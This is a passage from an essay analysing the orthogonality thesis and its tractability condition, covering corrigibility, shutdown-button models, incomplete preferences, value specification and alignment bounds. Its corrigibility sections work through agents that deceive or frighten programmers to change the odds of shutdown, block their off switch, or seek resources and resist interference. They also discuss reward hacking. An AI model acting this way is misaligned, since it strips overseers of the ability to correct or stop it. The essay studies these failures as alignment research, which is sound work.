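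Staying stupid for a thousand years is harder, because a helpful engineer might repair the damage. The agent could first build an intelligent machine to keep engineers away, so that the intelligence would be in that machine and not in the agent. If the goal also required that nothing intelligent ever pursue it, that requirement would be about how the goal is pursued, and the second restriction would apply.

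### An agent with reasons to change its goal

Miller and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites its utility function to win the trust of others. They expect this mostly when rewriting would serve the agent's old function better, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see its function.

One of their stories shows how an agent can lose its goal this way. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because the extra thumbtacks from cooperating are worth more than all the paperclips under their new utility functions. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it judged each change an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues say that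 it should have added a clause at the first rewrite against any later change that was bad by its original utility function.

The first restriction means that the definition of "tractable" ignores the difficulty of keeping a goal through such bargains. Most of this difficulty isn't specific to paperclips. An agent devoted to kindness could also gain from visibly binding itself to keep a promise, and so could someone making paperclips for money. But agents that already value keeping their word have less to rewrite, so some goals are easier to keep than others when rivals are watching. This is some evidence against the strong thesis in such a world, but not against the weak one.

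### Why the reason for acting causes trouble

The argument from the payment test depends on the task staying the same when the payment is removed. It doesn't stay the same for the goal "make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips". A paid person meets this description automatically because their reason is money, but removing the money also removes that reason. Their success therefore doesn't show that an unpaid agent could succeed, so the second restriction sensibly excludes this goal.

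A limit on outward behaviour, such as being unable to lie, is different. In another example, Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell raids the fields. Suppose the defender loses 0 if left alone, 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. If attackers know the defender might lie, they won't believe anything it says, so it always loses 10. If they know it can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, and they will infer from silence that the castle is weak. The defender then loses 50 on average.

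"Defend the castle without lying" is a harder goal than "defend the castle", but it is as hard for someone paid to do it as for someone who wants it for its own sake. The payment test therefore still works, and the weak thesis can cover the goal.

Goals about the agent's inner workings that an outsider could check, such as never running a chess program, fall between these two cases. The agent's computations are physical events, so one could say that such a goal specifies a result as well as a method. Yudkowsky's wording allows for degrees, since he writes that the thesis should apply *to the extent that* a goal doesn't single out particular methods of optimisation.

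### Rewriting "never lie"

Armstrong suggests a way to treat rules as ordinary goals. He says that many rule-based moral systems are equivalent to maximising a function that gives 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. For "never lie", this would be

U(h) = 1 if the agent tells no lie anywhere in its history h, and 0 otherwise.

In an isolated choice, this gives the same answer as the rule. But an agent that has lied once will score 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to be honest again, even though the rule still applies to its next statement.

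Subtracting a point for each lie fixes this but creates another problem. Suppose a technician is about to install faulty software that will make the agent lie once at each of the next ten steps, and the agent can stop him by lying once now. The agent lies because losing one point is better than losing ten, while someone who lived by the rule would refuse.

A designer could also make the penalty for each lie a tenth of what it would have been one step earlier. The penalties for the ten later lies would then total 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 0.111, compared with 1 for a lie now, so the agent tells the truth. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

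| Score | Does the agent avoid a second lie? | Does it tell one lie to prevent ten? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a history without lies, otherwise 0 | It has no reason to | It doesn't care, since it scores 0 either way |
| −1 per lie | Yes | Yes |
| −1 per lie, with the cost falling tenfold at each step | Yes | No |

So Armstrong is right that some function can reproduce the rule's answers in these cases. But an agent with that function hardly cares about its future honesty. It would rather tell those ten lies later for certain than take a 12% risk of telling one now.

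All three functions also turn a limit on the agent's actions into something to aim for. Suppose that each day of conversation carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the agent gives in to temptation and lies. It then has a 0.999^365 ≈ 69% chance of getting through a year without lying, and a 100% chance if it switches itself off before the first conversation. If these functions are all it cares about, it switches itself off, even though the rule doesn't require that.

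A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so an agent could also satisfy the goal by talking itself into believing whatever was convenient. To prevent that, the designer would have to specify how the agent forms its beliefs, and the goal would again be about how it thinks. The rewritten goal is tractable, since someone paid not to lie can keep quiet. Whether the weak thesis therefore covers the original rule depends on how much of the rule one is willing to lose in the rewriting.

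### Does self-reference break the thesis?

The forum post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that Armstrong's exception for goals about the agent's own intelligence is much broader than it looks. An agent that tries to improve the physical world is part of that world, so it needs a model that includes itself. The post divides such an agent into a world model, a value function and a search function that picks actions. The easiest action for the search function to find could be corrupting the world model so that everything looks wonderful. The model's wrong predictions could also lead the search function to pick actions that make them come true. The post concludes that a powerful agent must value keeping its world model intact to stay in working order, whatever else it wants. It accepts orthogonality for an AI that only plays chess, where this problem doesn't arise.

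The author also suggests that Arbital's definition might already allow for this, because self-reference could make the goal computationally intractable. The first restriction rules out that defence. The alleged difficulty is in keeping the agent working properly, so if it were real and worse for some goals than others, it would be evidence against the thesis.

The best reply in the comments is that an agent can keep its model of the world accurate as a means to its goal. An agent that wants paperclips needs to know where the wire is, so it has a reason not to corrupt that knowledge. The commenter concedes that the agent needs a decent model to begin with in order to work this out. Hibbard's agent, which scores what its model implies about the world, has the same kind of reason to keep the model accurate.

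Other readers object to treating the agent's parts as rivals. Suppose the paperclips are on the left, but the model's goal is for the agent to go right. The model could falsely report a horde of zombies on the left, but it would have to keep track of the real situation and work out which false report would succeed. It would need a model and a search function of its own, and those parts could deceive each other in the same way.

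A comment discusses an AI told to maximise paperclips "as counted by my paperclip-counting-machinery". A strong AI might tamper with the counter, but tampering achieves the goal because it is a sense-data goal, as with the delusion box.

Even if the post were right, it would show only that a powerful paperclip maximiser must also value an accurate world model. That is a small addition to its goals, and the maximiser would still make paperclips.

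### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They study the simplest case, a shutdown button. They require the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to prevent or cause the press, to build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

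In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The utility function is defined over this whole sequence. The agent gets its normal utility unless the programmers press the button, in which case it gets a fixed utility c for shutting down.

Suppose normal work is worth 100 to the agent, a press of the button is worth c, and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, which lowers the value of its normal work to 99. Honesty is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c and deception is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1c, so the agent deceives them if c is below 97.75. If it can instead raise the chance to 90% with the same loss of value, for example by frightening them, it does so if c is above 100.25. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist whenever such manipulative actions are available. The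 range of c in which the agent does neither shrinks as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. If the loss is 0.01, c has to be between about 99.98 and 100.

The natural remedy is to set c equal to what the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, so that it doesn't care whether the button is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as joining two utility functions with a switch that the agent wants to preserve but doesn't want to block or press. Matching the scores removes the reasons to block or press the button, but an agent that expects the same score either way won't use any resources to repair a broken one.

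*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to construct agents that satisfy all five demands. It also describes an agent that provably satisfies them and is still less corrigible than one would like, so the list doesn't fully capture corrigibility.

Soares and colleagues say that adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for exotic ways to influence them that don't match the penalty's definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues consider the search itself a mistake, even if it finds nothing, and want a system that never runs it. This is a requirement on the agent's cognitive algorithms, since two agents could behave identically even though only one had looked for a way to deceive. If corrigibility includes this requirement, it falls under the second restriction, and the weak thesis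 doesn't cover it.

### Ranking obedience above the task

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting certain conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), one condition is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has manipulated its shutdown button, only about what it can expect to happen afterward. A designer could drop this condition and score the agent's behavior directly.

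*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five objectives, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights must be far enough apart that the lower objectives can't outweigh the higher ones. In a simple case, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 would do. The truth score is +1 if every sentence is true and −1 otherwise, so with a weight of 6, a falsehood lowers the total by 12 points. Avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task can together add at most 7, so they can never make a falsehood worthwhile.

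This score checks statements against the facts and the agent's observations, so the agent can't improve it by changing its beliefs. But it penalizes an honest mistake as much as a lie, and it gives full marks to silence and to statements that are true but misleading.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for this agent meets all the demands except the one about successors, which doesn't arise. Over many rounds, he adds up the scores with a discount factor γ, and the agent again has the option of breaking a rule now to keep it later. His theorem rules this out only for very short-sighted agents, because it requires every safety margin to exceed 2M·γ/(1 − γ), where M is a limit on the score for one round. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than that objective's weight, and M is more than four times that weight, because three other objectives weigh even more. So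 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ < 1/9, and the agent must value the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one, much like the liar whose penalties shrink tenfold. Larger weights don't help, because they also increase M.

For a single round, Nayebi turns corrigibility into a goal that meets the tractability condition. Someone offered money to pursue it could wait for permission, leave the off switch alone and say only what they knew to be true. The goal covers how the agent acts, but not whether it looks for a way around its overseers.

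The demand about successors also makes corrigibility unusual, because the question of what kind of successor would share the agent's goal is part of the goal itself. For a paperclip maker, that question is separate from the search for paperclips. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, so he has his agent pass its own five objectives on to any agent it creates.

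He says his results "qualify" the orthogonality thesis, because designers who require verifiable corrigibility can use only some utility functions. This limits what designers should build, but it doesn't conflict with the weak thesis, which also covers agents that nobody should build.

### Preferences with gaps

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for ranked objectives and for incomplete preferences, which means the agent has no preference between some options. Thornley (2025) relies on incomplete preferences in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

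Suppose such an agent makes 10 paperclips if someone shuts it down on the first day and 100 if it runs until the tenth. It prefers 11 paperclips to 10 in a one-day run, but has no preference between either of these and a ten-day run with 100. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because an agent that valued both short runs exactly as much as the long one would value the short runs equally. So no single utility function can represent its preferences.

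The agent can block the button by giving up one paperclip, which raises the chance of the long run from 50% to 90%. An ordinary maximiser blocks it, because doing so raises the expected number of paperclips from 55 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Blocking yields 9 paperclips instead of 10 in the short run and 99 instead of 100 in the long run, so this agent leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

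*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in this direction with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. This gives the agent a reason to choose between lengths at random, as an agent with no preference between them might. An agent that chooses at random in training may still prefer some lengths over others in unfamiliar situations.

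The agent also places no particular value on keeping the button working. If a new power cable made the button less reliable but gave one extra paperclip at either length, the agent would install it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns about such side effects in general, and adds that an agent that accepts every correction may do serious damage before anyone tries to correct it.

In Thornley's proposal, corrigibility isn't one of the agent's goals, so the tractability condition doesn't cover it. The agent's goal is to make paperclips, which is an ordinary tractable goal among trajectories of the same length. It leaves the shutdown button alone because its preferences give it no reason to sacrifice anything to interfere. A reflective agent might fill the gaps in its preferences, and then it could have such a reason. If every sufficiently intelligent agent did this, a defender of orthogonality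 could not use the first restriction to blame the difficulty of making paperclips.

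## Does the condition leave out the cases that matter for safety?

Defenders of orthogonality exclude circular preferences from the space of goals. Geraschenko suspects that an agent that understood things like symmetry would have to give up many other goals too. One example might be the indifference of Parfit's man to pain on future Tuesdays. If anyone who fully grasped that one day is much like another had to drop this attitude, no very intelligent agent could have it.

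This leads to a dilemma about what "the space of goals" means. If it means every goal that our present understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, Geraschenko thinks the thesis is probably false, because undiscovered theorems may rule out some of those goals for powerful agents. If it means whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology and distracts people from finding out which goals those are.

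Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knows of that depends on orthogonality would still hold if circular preferences were excluded, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. Geraschenko agreed that it is unreasonable to expect all powerful AIs to end up with the same goal, but said this isn't the only alternative to orthogonality. For instance, Gandhi's refusal of the pill suggests that agents will *try* to keep their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

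The tractability condition can avoid the dilemma because the payment test keeps the thesis from being a tautology. For example, if people could easily arrange painful Tuesdays for money but no powerful agent could be indifferent to them, the thesis would be false for that goal. But with this condition, the thesis implies nothing about intractable goals, which might include the ones people most care about.

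### Can a failed attempt turn nice by itself?

Arbital gives two claims about safety as the reason for discussing orthogonality at all:

- It is possible to build a nice AI.
- It is possible to fail in the attempt, and the AI won't then decide to be nice by itself.

The claim about failed attempts is easier to support. Its main opponents think that any sufficiently intelligent AI would see that kindness is better than paperclips. A single possible agent that is very intelligent and still wants something bad would refute them, so the argument needs only one tractable bad goal, and making paperclips qualifies.

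Müller and his co-author Michael Cannon think this is hasty. They argue that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in nearly every domain of interest, and ethics is one of those domains. So it should be able to work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and change its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies with a version of the Gandhi argument. The AI could reflect on its goal, but it would judge any alternative, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips would result, and would nearly always keep the goal it had.

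The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips and must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". This sounds like the tautology in Geraschenko's dilemma, because it implies that any agent that abandons a goal never had it. Even with agents redescribed this way, the weak thesis would be false above some level of intelligence if every agent above that level had such a clause in its goal, because none of them would be a paperclip maximiser.

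The possibility of a paperclip maximiser shows only that a failed AI *might* not turn nice. The claim that it *won't* depends on the designs people actually produce. Arbital uses "pragmatic inevitability" for the possibility that almost every development method people could use leads to an AI that behaves as if it had some particular goal. If that goal were kindness, failed projects would turn out fine even though paperclip maximisers were possible. Nobody has shown anything of the kind, but the weak thesis doesn't rule it out.

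### What "nice" has to mean

The claim that a nice AI is possible also requires niceness itself to be tractable. Yudkowsky includes this requirement in the Arbital entry. He counts nice AIs among the possible designs only to the extent that niceness passes the payment test, and adds that there must be something physically achievable to do.

This condition is reasonable, but it means that the thesis assumes the hardest part. The thesis implies that some possible agent is nice if niceness is tractable, but it gives no reason to believe that niceness is tractable. Value loadability, or developers' freedom to choose an AI's utility function, is also not enough by itself. Arbital says that this freedom would let people make a value-aligned AI *if* they could also describe what to load.

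Niceness easily passes the payment test in everyday cases. Someone offered a billion dollars to be nice to a sick neighbour could bring soup, fetch medicine and ask what else would help. People already do such things unpaid. They also vaccinate children and put out fires, and they can agree that a toothache is bad without agreeing on a moral theory. If a goal is tractable when an agent can reliably advance it by acting rather than doing nothing, many forms of niceness are tractable.

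The person with the soup has a big advantage because they already have the human concept of niceness. An AI would have to acquire it, as it would have to acquire the concept of a paperclip. That may be feasible, since people leave plenty of evidence about what they like, but most of that evidence comes from small, familiar choices. A powerful agent might have to choose between a future with 10 billion people whose lives each score 9 for wellbeing and one with 100 billion whose lives each score 1. The larger population has more total wellbeing (100 billion against 90 billion), but the smaller one has a far higher average. Someone paid to be nice to humanity wouldn't know which to pick, however much they were paid.

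Both ways of counting rank either future above one in which everyone dies, so an AI wouldn't need to settle population ethics to avoid the disaster people fear most. Human values seem to meet the tractability condition for a range of choices that may be wide enough for an AI most people would call nice. It is much less clear that they meet it for an agent that wants the *best* future.

### Pointing at values instead of describing them

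A designer could refer to human values indirectly instead of writing them down, as with Christiano's agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly the idea that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wished to be. This description is short even if what it refers to is enormously complicated.

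The AI doesn't have to know everything in the envelope before it can act. Suppose it is 90% sure that the envelope contains reading A and otherwise expects reading B. It has a bold plan and a modest one:

| | Score under A | Score under B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Modest plan | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask first (cost 1), then pick the better plan | 99 | 59 | 95 |

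The agent does well by asking, and reasonably well with the modest plan if there is nobody to ask. A person paid to carry out unknown wishes would behave similarly. So a goal can be tractable even if the agent is uncertain about its content, as long as some plans are acceptable on every likely reading or the agent can learn more.

But an envelope contains a definite text, whereas what people would want if they knew more may depend on what they learn, in what order, and who explains it to them. If Alice would become a vegetarian if she read the philosophers before the cookbooks, but not if she read the cookbooks first, then "what Alice would want" has no single answer. A designer could choose an order or average over many, but that would add something that Alice's present values don't contain.

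Taylor raises a similar doubt about coherent extrapolated volition. She says that nobody has defined it mathematically and that any definition would be open to doubt. Even with an agreed definition, an AI could only guess at the result of such a large calculation, and its guesses would partly depend on how its designers had set it up to reason about calculations it can't finish.

### Do people have such values at all?

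Taylor also doubts that people have the right kind of values to point at. Human brains don't seem to divide neatly into beliefs and values. If some of our values never change through language or reflection, she expects them to concern things that mattered in evolution, such as food and social acceptance. Such values are unlikely to apply to the universe as physics describes it. The rest do change with argument, and she cites Peter Singer as a case in which reflection changed how people live as well as what they say. People can even switch between describing their basic motive as selfishness and describing it as altruism while behaving much as before.

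Häggström likewise notes that it is debatable whether humans have final goals. He suspects that we try out one life goal after another because we are confused about what we want, and he doesn't see this as a sign of intelligence that a rigid paperclip maximiser lacks.

Taylor concludes that aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is probably impossible, but that people can still have preferences about modest increases in intelligence, such as which tools to think with next year, and can proceed step by step. Wei Dai objected that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which we could recognise as ours. Taylor answered that our influence would be smaller than Dai supposes, and that it would work through a translation of our values that differs from the original.

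Geraschenko also prefers a step-by-step approach. He doesn't find orthogonality a convincing reason to believe in arbitrarily powerful agents with human values, and proposes aiming for humanity itself to grow more powerful. This has the advantage of starting with agents who already have human values. But if Taylor is right, the growth would change those values.

Taylor's argument is a serious objection to the idea that human values are a fixed utility function to be discovered. It is a weaker objection to niceness in the ordinary sense. A nurse can help a patient who has no coherent preferences about quantum fields, and she can adjust if he changes his mind about dinner. An AI could likewise help people as they are now and adjust as they change. But if Taylor is right, it couldn't work out from present human values what to do with the next billion years.

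### The cost of agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to measure how hard it is to align AI with many values at once. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives every state of some finite list a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and possibly different prior beliefs, send each other messages, and update their beliefs. They succeed on objective f if every pair of agents, i and k, ends up with

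|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε

with probability greater than 1 − δ, where Eᵢ[f] is agent i's expected score. They have to succeed on all M objectives.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and prior beliefs, no method of communication can achieve this with fewer than about

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, up to a constant factor. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lose a message. He infers that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

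The formula alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With the constant factor set to 1, logarithms to base 2 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, it gives:

| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 66 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 6.6 × 10^12 |
| 2^100 | 2 | 3.4 × 10^31 |

A million objectives and a thousand agents need less than a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. The bound is polynomial, so it is compatible with tractability as complexity theory usually defines it. It rules out tractability only if the number of objectives is exponentially large, as in the last row. Nayebi mentions this possibility, for example where there are about as many separate objectives as states of the world. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values are like that, since its proof relies on an objective constructed to be hard and not on measurements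 of what anyone values. The proof also appears in an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025).

A reader of a forum summary suggested that an AI could get most of the necessary information from its training text. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader answered that some bits are very easy to get, since 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) contain roughly 10^15 bits. That is about 150 times what the third row requires but far less than the fourth requires, and most of the text is presumably not about values.

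Nayebi gets a much larger bound by also assuming that each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, and that the agents first build a shared prior by one particular method. For some initial distributions of knowledge among the agents, the worst case then needs about M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the priors were. For two agents, one objective, ν = 0.1 and a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts, this comes to about 5 × 10^29 bits. That is far too many to exchange, but it is a worst case in which disagreements can lack any pattern that would let the agents settle many of them at once. Real disagreements usually have such patterns. For example, two people who disagree about the risks of a thousand medicines may find that the cause is a disagreement about one statistical method.

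Nayebi also gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power share a prior and have one objective with the very loose tolerance ε = 1/2, but must be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. His calculation gives far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This figure is an upper limit for his method, so it doesn't show that every method would be so slow. He does prove that a broad class of sampling methods can be very slow when agents disagree about rare events, since an agent that samples situations at random will see a one-in-a-million event about once in a million tries. This slowness is one reason he expects reward hacking in large environments.

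Agreement also differs from niceness. A doctor can relieve a patient's pain without sharing the patient's estimate of how good each possible world would be, and a group can agree on an estimate that is wrong. The factor N² includes pairs of AIs as well as pairs with a person, although people may not care whether their AIs agree with each other. A nice AI could be possible even if people could never explain niceness to an AI. The bounds therefore concern more what people can build than what the weak thesis covers.

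Nayebi is fairly optimistic, writing that "alignment is tractable in principle", provided people limit the number of objectives and use the structure of each task. He recommends choosing a small set of values that nearly everyone can accept, and offers his five corrigibility objectives as an example. This approach fits everyday cases, in which a few widely shared values are enough to tell helpful actions from harmful ones.

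### Dangerous systems without tractable goals

Yudkowsky's thesis is about agents with utility functions, but training may produce systems that don't have them. If an agent has separate parts for its model of the world, its goal and its planning, someone could in principle replace the goal and keep the other two. A system that learns directly which actions earn reward has no such parts. Its "goal" is spread across habits that may conflict, and it may be too vague to guide the system in unfamiliar cases. The system may also do badly if someone gives it a new reward, because the habits that earned the old one no longer work.

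A system without a utility function can still do harm. Suppose the controller of a chemical plant prefers valve setting A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, so the weak thesis implies nothing about the controller. But the controller may keep switching between settings until the valves wear out and the building floods.

An agent can also be dangerous because its goal is far too hard to achieve. For example, an agent without a quantum computer might want only to find a file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Its chance of success is about 10^-124 with 10^30 trials and about 10^-114 with 10^40. Both chances are practically zero, but the second is ten billion times larger, and the agent cares about nothing else. So it has a reason to use every power station and factory it can get for the search.

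Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. Häggström lists survival, self-improvement and resources among them. These means can be tractable even when the final goal isn't, and the agent's pursuit of electricity could harm people even if it never finds the file.

Other intractable goals are harmless. An agent that wants the hash of the whole universe to be zero, and knows that nothing it does can help, has no reason to take over a power station. An AI that wants only to switch itself off has a tractable goal and may threaten no one, even if its owners wanted something else. So failing the tractability condition doesn't make a system safe or dangerous. To tell which it is, we have to look at what the system does and what it would gain from more power.

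### If orthogonality fails for human values

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano writes that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news". People often imagine such a failure as good news because they expect a clever enough AI to turn out kind. But when Christiano imagines orthogonality failing, human values seem to him a much more likely failure case than paperclips.

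A nice superintelligence could be impossible for two reasons. First, niceness might be intractable, so that even a superintelligence paid to be nice couldn't work out how. The weak thesis would survive, because it covers only tractable goals, but it wouldn't support the claim that a nice AI is possible. Second, a superintelligence might be able to be nice for pay, but no powerful agent could keep niceness as a final goal. The weak thesis would then be false. Christiano raises a worry of this second kind, that powerful agents can reliably train themselves only towards goals about their own inputs.

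Yudkowsky's reply to Geraschenko, that a friendly agent should still exist, assumes what Christiano doubts. Restricting goals would not weaken the case for a friendly agent if it removed only circular preferences, but it would rule out both friendly agents and paperclip maximisers if it removed everything except goals about sense data.

The claim about failed attempts would hold even then, because an agent that cares only about its own reward signal isn't nice and may want to control anyone who could interfere with the signal. That claim therefore depends very little on orthogonality, while the claim that a nice AI is possible depends on the thesis holding for one particular, difficult goal.

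### From possible to likely

The Effective Altruism Forum post that polled readers about the thesis accuses people who use it of a "motte and bailey", in which they defend the modest claim that an unfriendly AI is possible and then argue as if they had shown that one is likely, or even almost certain. The post suggests that the language of the original papers is largely to blame. Armstrong, for example, concludes that we can't rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. Few things are perfectly reliable, so readers will naturally take this as a practical warning, although his arguments mostly concern which agents are possible.

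There are also reasons to expect intelligence and good behaviour to go together in the AIs people build, most obviously that nearly all developers want them to. A commenter, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, says that someone could in principle give a car any goal, but that this has almost no bearing on how real cars behave.

Defenders answer that they never meant the thesis to establish the danger on its own. Yudkowsky combines it with the claims that most goals give an AI reasons to seek resources and resist interference, and that AI could become very powerful very quickly. He concludes from these that unfriendly AI is a problem somebody has to solve, and he argues separately that the problem is *hard*. On this account, the thesis only removes a reason for complacency, the hope that intelligence brings kindness with it. That seems a fair view of what the weak thesis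 can do, and it requires no estimate of how likely any goal is.

Some defenders go further and say that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of all possible goals, so an AI whose goal is even slightly off will probably miss them. But a small target doesn't by itself make a miss likely, because the likelihood also depends on aim. Darts players regularly hit a dartboard that takes up a tiny part of a pub because they aim at it.

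Safety depends on how accurate developers are and how much harm an error does. Suppose, as a crude model, that a goal has 100 details and training gets each one right with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per detail, it is about 90%. If most errors are harmless, such as an AI slightly overrating the importance of punctuality, even the less accurate developers may usually be fine. But if a single error is enough for disaster, even the more accurate developers have about a 10% chance of causing one, which is far too high. The weak thesis would be true in all these cases.
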